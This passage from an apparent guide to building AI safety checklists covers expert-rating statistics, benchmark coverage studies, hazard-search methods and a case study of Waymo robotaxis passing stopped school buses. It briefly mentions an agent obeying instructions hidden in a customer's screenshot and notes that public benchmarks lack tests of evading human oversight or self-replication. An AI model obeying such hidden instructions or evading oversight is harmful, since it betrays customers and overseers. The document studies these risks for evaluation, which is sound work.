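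The statement of use comes first because it determines what counts as an omission. Suppose the company writes that the agent will chat in English with household customers about bills, refunds, house moves and cancellations, and will not handle business accounts. The checklist then leaves out business contracts deliberately, and the approval doesn't cover them. But if it has no entry on couples who separate and both claim the account, that is a gap, because some household customers will be in that situation.

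### How licensing bodies analyse a job

Licensing bodies usually begin by asking practitioners to rate a long list of work activities, called a task inventory. A panel of experts then links each activity to the skills it requires. HumRRO's study of New York teachers followed this method. Mark Raymond, a research director at the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States, describes several ways to judge these links in *Integrating Competency Modeling with Traditional Job and Practice Analysis* (2018). The panel might rate how important a topic is for a task, what level of knowledge a minimally proficient person needs, or how likely someone who lacks the skill is to do the task badly. The last rating is the most useful for a safety checklist because it concerns what goes wrong without the skill.

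The broadband company can do much the same, because it already employs people who answer customer chats. It might ask 60 of them to rate 80 activities, including closing the account of a customer who has died. A panel would then work out what that activity requires, such as knowing who may act for the dead customer and whether the exit fee still applies. A test made only of refund conversations would not check for knowledge of either.

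Staff can rate only the activities on the form, which was the flaw in New York's teacher surveys. An open question at the end helps, provided somebody acts on the answers. But staff also describe the job as people do it, so even a perfect survey would probably not reveal mistakes that an AI agent might make and human advisers don't, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a customer's screenshot.

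### Where AI lists come from

Developers and evaluators therefore draw on other sources as well.

| Source | Starting point | Possible entry for the broadband agent | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An adversary with a goal and some access | Ignores instructions hidden in attachments | Harm that nobody intends |
| Hazard analysis | A harm, traced back to the failures that could cause it | Does not cut off a line that carries a medical alarm | Harms the analysts did not imagine |
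| Incident records | Failures that have already happened | Does not invent a refund policy | New failures, and old ones nobody reported |
| Occupational task database | Tasks that people perform in a job | Transfers the service to a new address | Failures that only software has |
| Statement of intended behaviour | The developer's rules for its model | Tells customers who ask that it is an AI | Situations the rules do not mention |

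Job analysis describes existing work, whereas a statement of intended behaviour sets out what a system should do and may omit half of what matters to customers. Threat models and hazard analyses deal with events that may never have happened, so the people who rate them have no recent work to draw on. Their ratings are estimates, which are usually weaker evidence than a practitioner's report of what she does every day.

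These sources have different gaps, so one can be used to check another. The company loses that check if it uses all five to write the first draft. It would do better to write the draft from the staff survey, the threat model and the hazard analysis, then check it against the incident records.

### Entries that fit every job

Many professions have replaced or supplemented task lists with competency models, in which an organisation sets out the broad qualities it wants in its members. The Canadian framework for doctors, CanMEDS, has seven roles, including leader and health advocate. Raymond cites a review of ten health professions in which many of the same competencies were essential to all ten. If licensing bodies took this literally, he argues, their tests would be so similar that no one could tell from the content which profession a test was for. Real licensing tests differ a great deal,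 so the competencies must leave out most of what a test needs.

His first reason is that people tend to rate almost any competency as very important, whatever the job, because it sounds admirable. He adds that a competency such as communication mixes several traits, including empathy, conscientiousness and fluency, and that question writers given only the word "advocacy" will produce very different questions. Finally, he notes that competency models are meant to inspire superior performance, whereas a licence certifies that someone meets the minimum standard.

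In the late 1990s a task force of industrial psychologists asked personnel specialists to compare job analysis and competency modelling on ten criteria. The specialists rated job analysis higher on nine, and competency modelling higher only on linking behaviour to business goals. Raymond still sees some value in competency models because they draw attention to personal qualities that task lists tend to neglect.

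"Robust" and "honest" have the same defects when they appear on an AI checklist. Experts would probably call both essential for the broadband agent, a coding assistant and a system that summarises medical records. A list of such words would be identical for all three, although the coding assistant might do the most harm by deleting files and the summariser by leaving out an allergy.

Raymond's remedy is to anchor each competency in specific activities. In his example, doctors need communication skills partly because they discuss end-of-life care with dying patients. The company can ask in the same way where honesty comes up in its agent's work. One such moment is when a customer wants to leave and doesn't know about the exit fee. A testable entry would read:

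> When a household customer asks to cancel and the account has an exit fee, the agent states the correct amount before it processes the cancellation. This applies however the customer words the request, including when the customer says leaving is free. The agent fails if it states a wrong amount or mentions the fee only afterwards.

Two reviewers can mark a conversation against this entry and check whether they agree. An agent that claims to have sent a refund it never sent needs a separate entry. "Honest" may turn into six or seven entries, and if the agent passes them all, the company should report those results rather than call the agent honest. "Robust" also needs to be split into entries, starting with what the agent must withstand, because slang and a hidden instruction require very different tests.

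The headings on a list need checking too. In one study that Raymond describes, mathematics teachers sorted test questions by how similar they seemed. Statistical analysis of the piles produced categories that differed from the official ones and gave more meaningful subscores. Raymond also used this method, with 25 experts sorting more than 100 veterinary activities. If the broadband company's staff put "states the exit fee" in the same pile as "calculates the exit fee", the tests may not justify separate scores for honesty and accuracy.

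### What agreement among experts shows

Once the company has a draft, experts rate the entries. The most widely used way to count their votes is the content validity ratio, which the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe published in 1975, when civil rights law was bringing employment tests before American courts. Each expert marks an entry as essential, as useful but not essential, or as not necessary. With N experts, of whom nₑ choose "essential", the ratio is

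CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

If nine of ten experts call the exit fee entry essential, the ratio is (9 − 5) / 5 = 0.8. The ratio is 1 if all the experts call it essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do.

Lawshe also published critical values, the lowest ratios that would be unlikely to arise if every expert tossed a coin. His value for ten experts was 0.62. Eight votes produce a ratio of 0.6, so an entry needed nine. The critical values generally fall as panels get larger, but in his table they rise from 0.75 for eight experts to 0.78 for nine. Lawshe and his colleague Lowell Schipper, who had calculated the table, had both died, and nobody knew what method Schipper had used. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, treated the rise as an error and issued a new table. Their value for ten experts was 0.52, so an entry with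 eight votes would pass.

The correction was wrong. In *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, Ayre and Scally (2014) calculated the exact probabilities. Ten coin tosses can fall in 1,024 ways, and 56 of them have eight or more heads, a chance of 5.5 per cent, which is just over Lawshe's 5 per cent limit. Only 11 have nine or more heads, a chance of 1.1 per cent. Nine votes are therefore necessary, and the exact critical value is 0.80. The odd rise was real, because seven votes out of eight give 0.75, eight out of nine give 0.78, and a panel can't cast a fraction of a vote. Wilson and colleagues had approximated these whole numbers with a smooth curve and left out the usual adjustment. Ayre and Scally advise against using the 2012 table but consider lists built with Lawshe's original values safe. A company that used the 2012 table should check its votes again against the exact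 values.

Even with the right table, beating a coin toss is a low standard. In a panel of 40, an entry passes with 26 votes, even though 14 experts didn't think it essential. A coin toss is also a questionable model of a careless expert, because experts choose between three boxes, not two. If each box were equally likely, the chance of seven or more votes out of ten would be about 2 per cent, so seven votes would be enough. Long lists also make it more likely that some entry will pass by chance. If ten experts tossed coins over 100 entries, about one entry would get nine votes.

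None of this helps with a hazard that nobody proposed. Statistics By Jim, a teaching site, notes that the ratio separates necessary questions from unnecessary ones but does not identify missing parts of the subject. Every entry on the company's draft could score 1 even if the draft omitted a hazard that later harmed a customer. The average ratio for the whole list, called the content validity index, can also mislead, because it rises whenever the company deletes an entry that scores below the average.

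Counting votes can also remove a hazard that somebody proposed. Suppose one of the ten experts has worked on fraud and knows how criminals talk advisers into revealing where a customer has moved. The other nine have never seen this happen and mark the entry as unnecessary. Its ratio is (1 − 5) / 5 = −0.8, so it is removed under Lawshe's rule. The rule makes sense for a skill that nine in ten experts say the job doesn't need. For a hazard, the company should ask the one expert to explain how the harm would come about, and drop the entry only if somebody can show that the harm couldn't happen.

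### Deciding how much to test each entry

Licensing bodies can combine the survey ratings with the linkage judgements to work out how many questions each topic should get. Raymond recommends setting out the result as a table, with topics in rows and competencies in columns. For 200 test conversations, the company's first version might look like this.

| Topic | Works out the right amount | Tells the customer what matters before acting | Keeps to its permissions |
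|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| House moves | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Cancellations | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The two zeros should concern anyone who reads the table. The company had thought of permissions only in connection with the £50 limit. Asking what the agent must not do during a house move leads fairly quickly to the fraud expert's hazard, since an abusive former partner could pose as the customer and ask which address the service is moving to. Reviewers can easily spot missing combinations in a two-way table, but they can't use it to find a row that was left out.

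After adding the entry, the company must decide how many conversations to give it. A common method is to multiply frequency by importance. Suppose that, on five-point scales, explaining a bill scores 5 × 3 = 15, working out a refund 4 × 3 = 12, booking an engineer 4 × 2 = 8 and protecting an address 1 × 5 = 5. The total is 40, so protecting an address gets an eighth of the test, or 25 conversations. An agent that gave the address away one time in ten would still have about a 7 per cent chance of passing all 25. Multiplying works for required abilities, where the aim is a fair sample of the job. For a rare and severe hazard, the company should base the number of tests on the failure rate it can tolerate.

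A checklist needs some measure of severity, which most published safety tests lack. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. Of those, 14 gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The paper recommends following fields that already have severity scales, such as trauma medicine, where doctors grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

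### Comparing the list with an outside source

The company can now check the list against the incident records it held back. It might take 300 past complaints, try to match each one to an entry, and read closely those that don't match any. If 27 don't match, the list misses 9 per cent of the complaints, and the company can use those 27 to write new entries. A safety authority could check a list of driving competencies for automated vehicles against crash records in the same way.

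*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison between what developers ought to assess and what public benchmarks test. The researchers took 13 capabilities and nine propensities, the Code's word for behavioural tendencies, from the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. They compared this list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which leading developers commonly cite in their public documents. Experts labelled 597 questions by hand, and the researchers chose the language model that agreed with them best to label the rest. Its agreement score was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

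On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. One question can count towards several categories. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automated AI research, which are the capabilities that matter most for keeping AI systems under human control. Five questions dealt with autonomy, 17 with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 31 with offensive hacking.

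Prandi and colleagues describe the 61.6 per cent as a share of the questions relevant to regulation, but their counts give that figure only as a share of all the questions in each benchmark. The figure also averages very different tests. About 93 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tries to elicit common misconceptions, concern hallucination, against 7 per cent in BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a set of academic and professional exam questions. The researchers counted a wrong answer there as a hallucination, although a model can get a question wrong without making anything up. As they point out, 61.6 per cent therefore overstates the real coverage of even the best-covered entry.

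Some of the smaller counts have the same weakness. The researchers found 813 questions on misalignment with human values, but most test knowledge of the ethical theories covered in philosophy exams. An agent can answer such questions correctly and still lie to a customer about the exit fee.

The sample of 597 questions was too small to confirm the zeros. If 100 of the 194,955 questions were about evading oversight, a random sample of that size would miss all of them about three times in four. The result is still easy to believe, because exam-style questions are a poor way to test whether a system can copy itself, and a few missed questions would change little. The choice of benchmarks matters more. The researchers left out coding tests, some of which are relevant to automated AI research, and they acknowledge that developers also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations.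 They therefore found that six well-known public benchmarks can't support an approval on these points, which doesn't mean that nobody tests for them.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a paper on testing AI agents, overstates this finding. It reports zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", but the finding covers only six benchmarks. Caban's warning about tests of "tool use" is better supported. He points out that such a test may include only behaviour that a program can score automatically, such as whether a call to another piece of software succeeded. He also cites a review of 84 papers on agents, of which 83 per cent measured technical performance and only 30 per cent looked at the people using the system.

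More than a year after the EU comparison, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still described the evidence on the relevant capabilities and propensities as "scattered and unevenly evaluated". Because so little was known about them, some earlier researchers had studied a system's permissions and surroundings instead. That is often sensible for a company too. If it can't write a convincing test of whether its agent could exploit the payment software, it can put a hard limit on what the software will pay and test that limit.

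### Looking for hazards that nobody listed

Comparing a list with an outside source reveals only the omissions that someone has already written down. To see how many safety benchmarks go further, Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 by how well people understood the risks and whether they were looking for them. Of these, 170 tested known risks with prepared prompts, 33 searched for new forms of a known risk, and five covered problems familiar from other research, such as the drop in performance when real data differ from training data. Only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. This last category is hard to define, because a risk stops being unforeseen once someone builds a test for it, but the definitions can't explain such a large imbalance.

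They propose several ways to search more widely. Fuzzing, which needs the fewest resources, uses a program to alter existing test prompts repeatedly and keep the versions that cause failures. The broadband company could start with one prompt in which a customer begs for a £60 refund and generate thousands of variants, including some written half in Welsh and some asking for two payments of £30. The request for split payments might well expose a loophole. But fuzzing usually finds new ways to trigger a failure that the testers already had in mind, and is unlikely to uncover the address hazard from a set of refund requests.

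A second proposal is to have language models write the tests. Yu and colleagues credit this method with finding unexpected behaviour, including some that gets worse as models get larger. A model that writes tests may share blind spots with the model being tested, particularly if both come from the same developer, so the company should use more than one model to write them. Running many agents together can reveal failures that no single agent shows, such as herding, where each copies the others. Such failures would matter to the company if its refund agent began dealing with customers' own AI agents.

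The remaining proposals involve outsiders. Developers could open a portal where anyone may submit a failure. They would then check the submissions, add the valid ones to the next version of the test and credit the people who found them. Developers could also involve the people a system affects in designing its tests. A domestic abuse charity would probably have raised the address problem at the first meeting. For a company with a small budget, a few such conversations may be more useful than a month of fuzzing.

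None of these methods shows when to stop searching, but a method ecologists use to count fish gives a rough answer. Suppose two teams search for hazards separately. The first finds 20 and the second finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 15 may be about half of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams have found 25, which would leave about five. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. If the teams worked from the same threat model, the estimate is nearly useless.

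The company should write down whatever it decides to leave out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed specify which risks they cover and which they don't. A useful record names each hazard the company considered but did not test, the reason, and what would make the company reconsider. An entry might read, "We did not test attempts to obtain a customer's new address over several conversations, because our test software starts every conversation afresh. Until we can test this, the agent does not disclose addresses."

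## Worked case: the driving competencies expected of automated vehicles

Checking a list against incident records doesn't help when a system fails at something already on the list. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, included school buses in the driving competencies it published in 2018. In September 2025, its cars began driving past stopped school buses while children were getting on and off. Most of the incidents known to federal regulators happened after Waymo's software fix.

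### From 28 competencies to 47

In automated driving, a behavioural competency is something a vehicle must be able to do in traffic, such as joining a fast road or giving way to pedestrians. Most of these competencies combine a capability with a behaviour. For example, a car's software must recognise a bus before the car can stop for it, and the car may still fail to stop once the software has recognised the bus.

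In its *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015), the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed making such a list part of official approval. Manufacturers would certify their vehicles against a set of competencies, and an outside organisation would give each vehicle a driving test. The DMV wrote that together these certifications would "validate the readiness" of the vehicle. The draft also required a licensed driver in the car, ready to take over. Manufacturers would hold a provisional three-year permit and report monthly on safety and performance. The draft excluded cars that could run with nobody inside.

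The DMV also asked California PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, to organise a review of the competencies by outside experts. PATH published its own list in 2015. According to Rao, Deosthale and colleagues (2021), PATH considered these competencies necessary but far from sufficient for driving on public roads. Kane makes the same claim about the bar examination. The 2021 report, *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements Used to Define Driving Scenarios*, was written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency.

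The US Department of Transportation later recommended that vehicles capable of doing all the driving, at least under some conditions, demonstrate at least 28 competencies. Rao and colleagues say in one place that PATH's list has 24 entries and in another that it has 28, and don't explain the difference. The larger number matches the federal one, and their combined table has 47 entries, which is 28 plus the 19 that Waymo added. Federal officials may have extended a list of 24. Or both numbers may describe the same list. The first 28 entries in the table include four pairs that separate detecting something, such as an emergency vehicle, from dealing with it, and counting each pair once gives 24.

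Federal guidance on these matters, including NHTSA's later *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, was voluntary, but California drafted rules under which manufacturers would certify that they acted in "accordance" with it. In *Coalition provides comments on California's proposed regulations for autonomous vehicles*, published by the R Street Institute, critics objected that the DMV had not explained how it would verify such a statement. Such a certificate records what the manufacturer believes without giving a reviewer any of the evidence for it.

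Waymo's 19 additions include motorcyclists, railway crossings, faded road markings and school buses. *Handling the Everyday Tasks of Driving* uses a left turn across oncoming traffic to show how Waymo tests a competency. Engineers stage dozens of versions on a closed course, adding more lanes of traffic, a large truck that blocks the view or a very short green light. A simulator then turns each version into hundreds more. Waymo calls this a starting point and follows it with driving on public roads. As with fuzzing, a variation reveals a fault only if the pass criterion is right.

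In November 2021, the engineering standards body SAE International published the industry's own guide, *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles*. It sets out a method for breaking driving down into elementary behaviours, choosing a metric for each and linking them to situations in the area where the vehicle will operate. SAE claims only that the results give a "directional indication" of safety and contribute to a manufacturer's wider case, which is a much weaker claim than California made in 2015. SAE also recognises that a vehicle may use several behaviours at once, which turned out to matter for school buses.

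### Comparing the competencies with crash data

Rao and colleagues compared the 47 competencies with 36 types of pre-crash scenario, such as a car running into a vehicle stopped ahead. The scenarios come from American records of crashes involving human drivers from 2011 to 2015. The researchers wanted to work out what information others need to reproduce a driving scenario, and they chose five families of scenarios as examples. They were not trying to certify vehicles, and they state that these families are neither necessary nor sufficient for judging safety. Their tables still show how much of a competency list a reasonable choice of scenarios can miss.

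| Scenario family | Share of crashes | Competencies matched |
|---|---|---|
| Running into a vehicle ahead | 31 per cent | 4 |
| Vehicle ahead changes lanes | 12 per cent | 3 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and animals | 7 per cent | 8 |
| Crossing paths, mostly at junctions | 20 per cent | 4 |
| Merging | Not applicable | 6 |

The last column adds up to 25, but several competencies appear in more than one family, so the five families match only 20 different ones. Another 12, such as responding to a sensor fault or an ambulance, could come up in any scenario. Rao and colleagues don't count these as gaps, although none has its own scenario. The remaining 15 are uncovered, including school buses, motorcyclists, roundabouts, police officers directing traffic, and five entries on roadworks, detours and closures.

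The selection looks thorough by share of crashes, since the four families with crash figures account for about 71 per cent of them. But it leaves out almost a third of the competencies on the list, or 27 of the 47 if each entry needs its own scenario. Crash frequency can also mislead within a family. In the family of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, about 72 per cent of the crashes are with animals.

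School buses are hard to find in this kind of data because the scenario types describe how vehicles and people were moving, so a child hit after getting off a bus would appear as a pedestrian crash. A driver who illegally passes a stopped bus without hitting anybody doesn't appear at all. Rao and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They considered competencies as well as crashes because automated vehicles might crash in ways that human drivers seldom do. Their 15 gaps show only what the five families leave out, and Waymo may have tested every one of them.

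A scenario can also fail to test what its designers intended. Scott Schnelle, who worked on the NHTSA report, later moved to Waymo. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, he, Kusano and colleagues describe running some of the hardest European and American track tests for driver-assistance systems on a Waymo car. In one, a child-sized mannequin comes out from behind two parked cars, and the vehicle has to brake in time. The Waymo's sensors picked up the mannequin before it went behind the cars, so the vehicle slowed early and no emergency arose. To create an emergency, the engineers parked two more vehicles in the way, blocked the gaps underneath and deleted a junction from the Waymo's digital map.

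The vehicle avoided a collision in every run, with or without such changes. Schnelle and colleagues conclude that testers can't apply these tests unchanged to a car that does all the driving. Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the difficulty is real. Passing the original test is a good sign about early braking but gives little evidence about emergency braking, while passing the altered test shows how the vehicle performs with an altered map. Regulators will have to face the same difficulty, because bodies including the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which prepares international vehicle regulations, have been developing their own track and simulation tests.

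### The school bus record

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and state laws require other drivers to stop. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a bus showing these signals. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

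Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA in December. It designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users are about to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on to clear the road. According to Waymo, the fault appeared only with this release, although the rule about priority vehicles was older.

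Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a company committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo validated the fix and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, then recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The recall required no further changes to the cars, since all of them already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

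The Austin school district in Texas said Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended" in a statement quoted by Government Technology. It described a Waymo that drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. By early January the district knew of 20 violations in the school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta.

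On the morning of 12 January 2026, after the fix, an empty Waymo approached a school bus loading students on a four-lane street in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is still investigating this and similar incidents, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

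In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the reason, that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car that passes a stopped bus is cited only if somebody records it and acts on the recording. A better measure would be the number of violations per stopped bus that Waymo's cars met, before and after the fix.

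### Which link failed

The list named the hazard, but "Detect and respond to school buses" is a poor entry because the car in Atlanta arguably satisfied it by stopping before driving on. The car would have passed a simulated test that ended once it stopped. A better entry would require the car to remain stopped until the bus turns off its red lights and retracts its stop arm.

Generalising from one set of results is also doubtful because the software changed. Any school bus tests that Waymo ran before the August release tested a system that predicted other road users' behaviour differently. The recall report doesn't describe what was tested before that release, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo omitted the school bus tests, used the wrong pass criterion, or ran good tests on simulated buses that didn't trigger the fault.

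Ordinary road testing would probably have missed the school bus violations as well. The vehicles received twelve citations in about seven weeks while driving two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 100,000-mile road test would have a 92 per cent chance of producing none. Violations certainly outnumbered citations, but even several times as many would be easy to miss unless the testers sought out school buses.

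The fault also arose from the interaction of two sensible requirements, to stop for school buses and not to obstruct them. A car could pass a separate test of each and still drive off when its software treated the two as conflicting. A list of 47 entries has 1,081 possible pairs, too many to test thoroughly on a track, but in most pairs the two entries are unrelated. An engineer could start with pairs that call for opposite actions in the same place, such as waiting and moving out of the way.

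In the January incident, the software stopped the car and sent the right question to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. A test of the car alone would miss this kind of failure. An approval for driverless service therefore has to cover the remote assistants too, including what they can see on their screens, how long they have to answer, and what the car does if their answer contradicts its sensors.

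The strongest evidence of failure concerns the link between test results and performance in use. Waymo reported that its fix had passed validation, yet most of the incidents NHTSA has counted came later, and NHTSA has not established why. If the original fault persisted, Waymo's validation tests did not represent the buses its cars would meet. If the later incidents had other causes, such as errors by remote assistants, the fix may have worked as intended while the cars kept failing the checklist's school bus entry. The second possibility would be a more serious problem for the checklist, because it would mean that nobody had validated how the cars behave around school buses, only the repair.

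An approval has to state, before the results come in, whether it judges automated vehicles against the law or against human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, and the five other vehicles in Austin suggest that this comparison has some basis. A company could argue that its cars should be on the road if they break this law less often than people do. But the law doesn't exempt drivers who are better than average, and a fault in one software release can affect thousands of cars within weeks.

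### What the overall crash rate can settle

Waymo defends its record mainly with crash statistics, claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times's analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), is more independent and shows that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year because there were more cars on the road. The analysis compares Waymo with its own past, so it doesn't confirm the claimed advantage over human drivers.

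Even if Waymo's figures are correct, they don't measure how often its cars illegally pass school buses. The violations in the recall report involved no collisions, so a crash rate doesn't include them and could fall while violations rose. Waymo also pointed out in the report that the sensors and software for avoiding people still worked as its cars passed the buses. That would reduce the danger, but probably not to zero, because the law requires drivers to stop partly so that the safety of a child who steps out unseen doesn't depend on a driver braking in time. A separate crash in Santa Monica, California, shows the risk. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a student ran into the road from between queued cars outside a school, and a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but still hit her. She reported minor injuries.

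Construction zones have followed a similar course to school buses. Two of the 28 federal competencies concern work zones, and both are among the 15 that NHTSA's five scenario families do not cover. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 units of its driving system after its vehicles entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). It had suspended freeway rides in May, and it resumed them later in the year. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

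California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), the DMV said the latest incidents happened after corrective action. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

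Because the list is so broad, two matches are too little evidence to treat the 15 uncovered competencies as a forecast of where Waymo's cars would fail. Some failures also fit the list badly. For example, Waymo also issued a recall because its cars had driven into standing water, which none of the 47 entries mentions, although one covers unexpected weather such as a rainstorm.

### From lists to safety cases

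Developers of automated vehicles increasingly treat competency results as one part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SAE's guide describes competency results the same way. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's guidelines for approving a new deployment, which it describes as an assessment of the remaining risk.

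A safety case for stopping for school buses would start with a claim, such as that the car remains stopped for as long as the law requires. It would then give evidence that the software recognises the bus, that no other rule overrides the stop, that remote assistants answer correctly, and that engineers repeat the tests after any change to the software that predicts other vehicles' movements. A reviewer could ask for any missing evidence, whereas a checklist would show only a tick beside "school buses".

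A company still has to think of the right claims, and it usually judges its own evidence. Having a documented method for judging the remaining risk did not prevent the release that sent cars past school buses, which came three months after Favarò and colleagues published their guidelines in May 2025.

California's 2026 rules apply to some of the people and equipment that support the car. The California DMV defines a manufacturer's "designee" to include anyone the manufacturer authorises to give its vehicles remote support, which would cover an assistant doing the same job as the one in Michigan. The rules also mention protecting remote assistance systems from cyber threats.

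Under the freeway ban, Waymo can still carry passengers on California's ordinary streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. To bring driverless cars back to the freeways, it must give the DMV evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The 28 federal competencies also covered construction zones and emergency vehicles. Under the 2015 draft, Waymo would have certified such competencies itself and taken an outside driving test, but the DMV now intends to review the evidence before it lifts the ban.

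## Checking that each test measures the item it is named after

A driving test that ends as soon as the car stops for a school bus doesn't measure whether the car waits. Any checklist entry can have this problem, because a test's name shows only what its designers meant to measure. Testers can check for it in four steps, starting with the one that takes the least work: define the property, read the test questions, look for ways to pass or fail for the wrong reason, and compare the results with those of other tests.

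The broadband company can write its own test of the £50 limit. For a broader entry, such as "treats customers alike whatever their sex or race", it will be tempted to borrow a published benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how carefully researchers build such benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, searched for those about language model benchmarks, and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the rest and kept 445, each introducing a new or substantially changed benchmark.

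### Defining the property

The review ends with a checklist for people who build benchmarks. The table sets its eight parts beside what the reviewers found.

| Part of the checklist | What the benchmark's makers should do | Found in the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Say precisely what the property is and what it excludes, and measure its parts separately | 78 per cent define the property, but about half of the definitions are contested |
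| Other skills | Control for abilities that the test needs but does not mean to measure | 21 per cent require a structured answer format, which can itself defeat a model |
| Choice of questions | Sample from a defined pool and check the quality of every question | 17 per cent use random sampling for at least some questions |
| Reused material | Say where it came from and compare results with the original | About four in ten reuse earlier benchmarks or exams |
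| Leaked questions | Test for leaks and keep some questions private | No figure given |
| Statistics | Justify the number of questions and report the uncertainty in the scores | 16 per cent report uncertainty or use statistical tests |
| Analysis of errors | Find out whether failures come from the property or from something else | No figure given |
| Justification | Explain why this task and this scoring rule fit the definition | 53 per cent offer evidence of validity |

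The figure for statistics is the most worrying for anyone who approves systems by score. Suppose one agent handles 97 per cent of 200 conversations correctly and another handles 95 per cent, a difference of four conversations. Two equally good agents would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. A buyer cannot know this from a benchmark that reports only the two percentages.

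Many benchmarks also use a convenience sample, a set of questions chosen because they were easy to get. About 12 per cent relied on such samples entirely. One passage in the paper implies that 39 per cent used them at least in part, but another puts the figure at 27 per cent. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on old papers doesn't predict how it will perform on problems with larger numbers.

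These findings depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A count of benchmarks that report uncertainty is probably more reliable than a judgement about whether a definition is contested. The reviewers also found only 18 benchmarks with claims that went beyond their own definitions, but this is weak reassurance because claims can easily stay within a vague definition.

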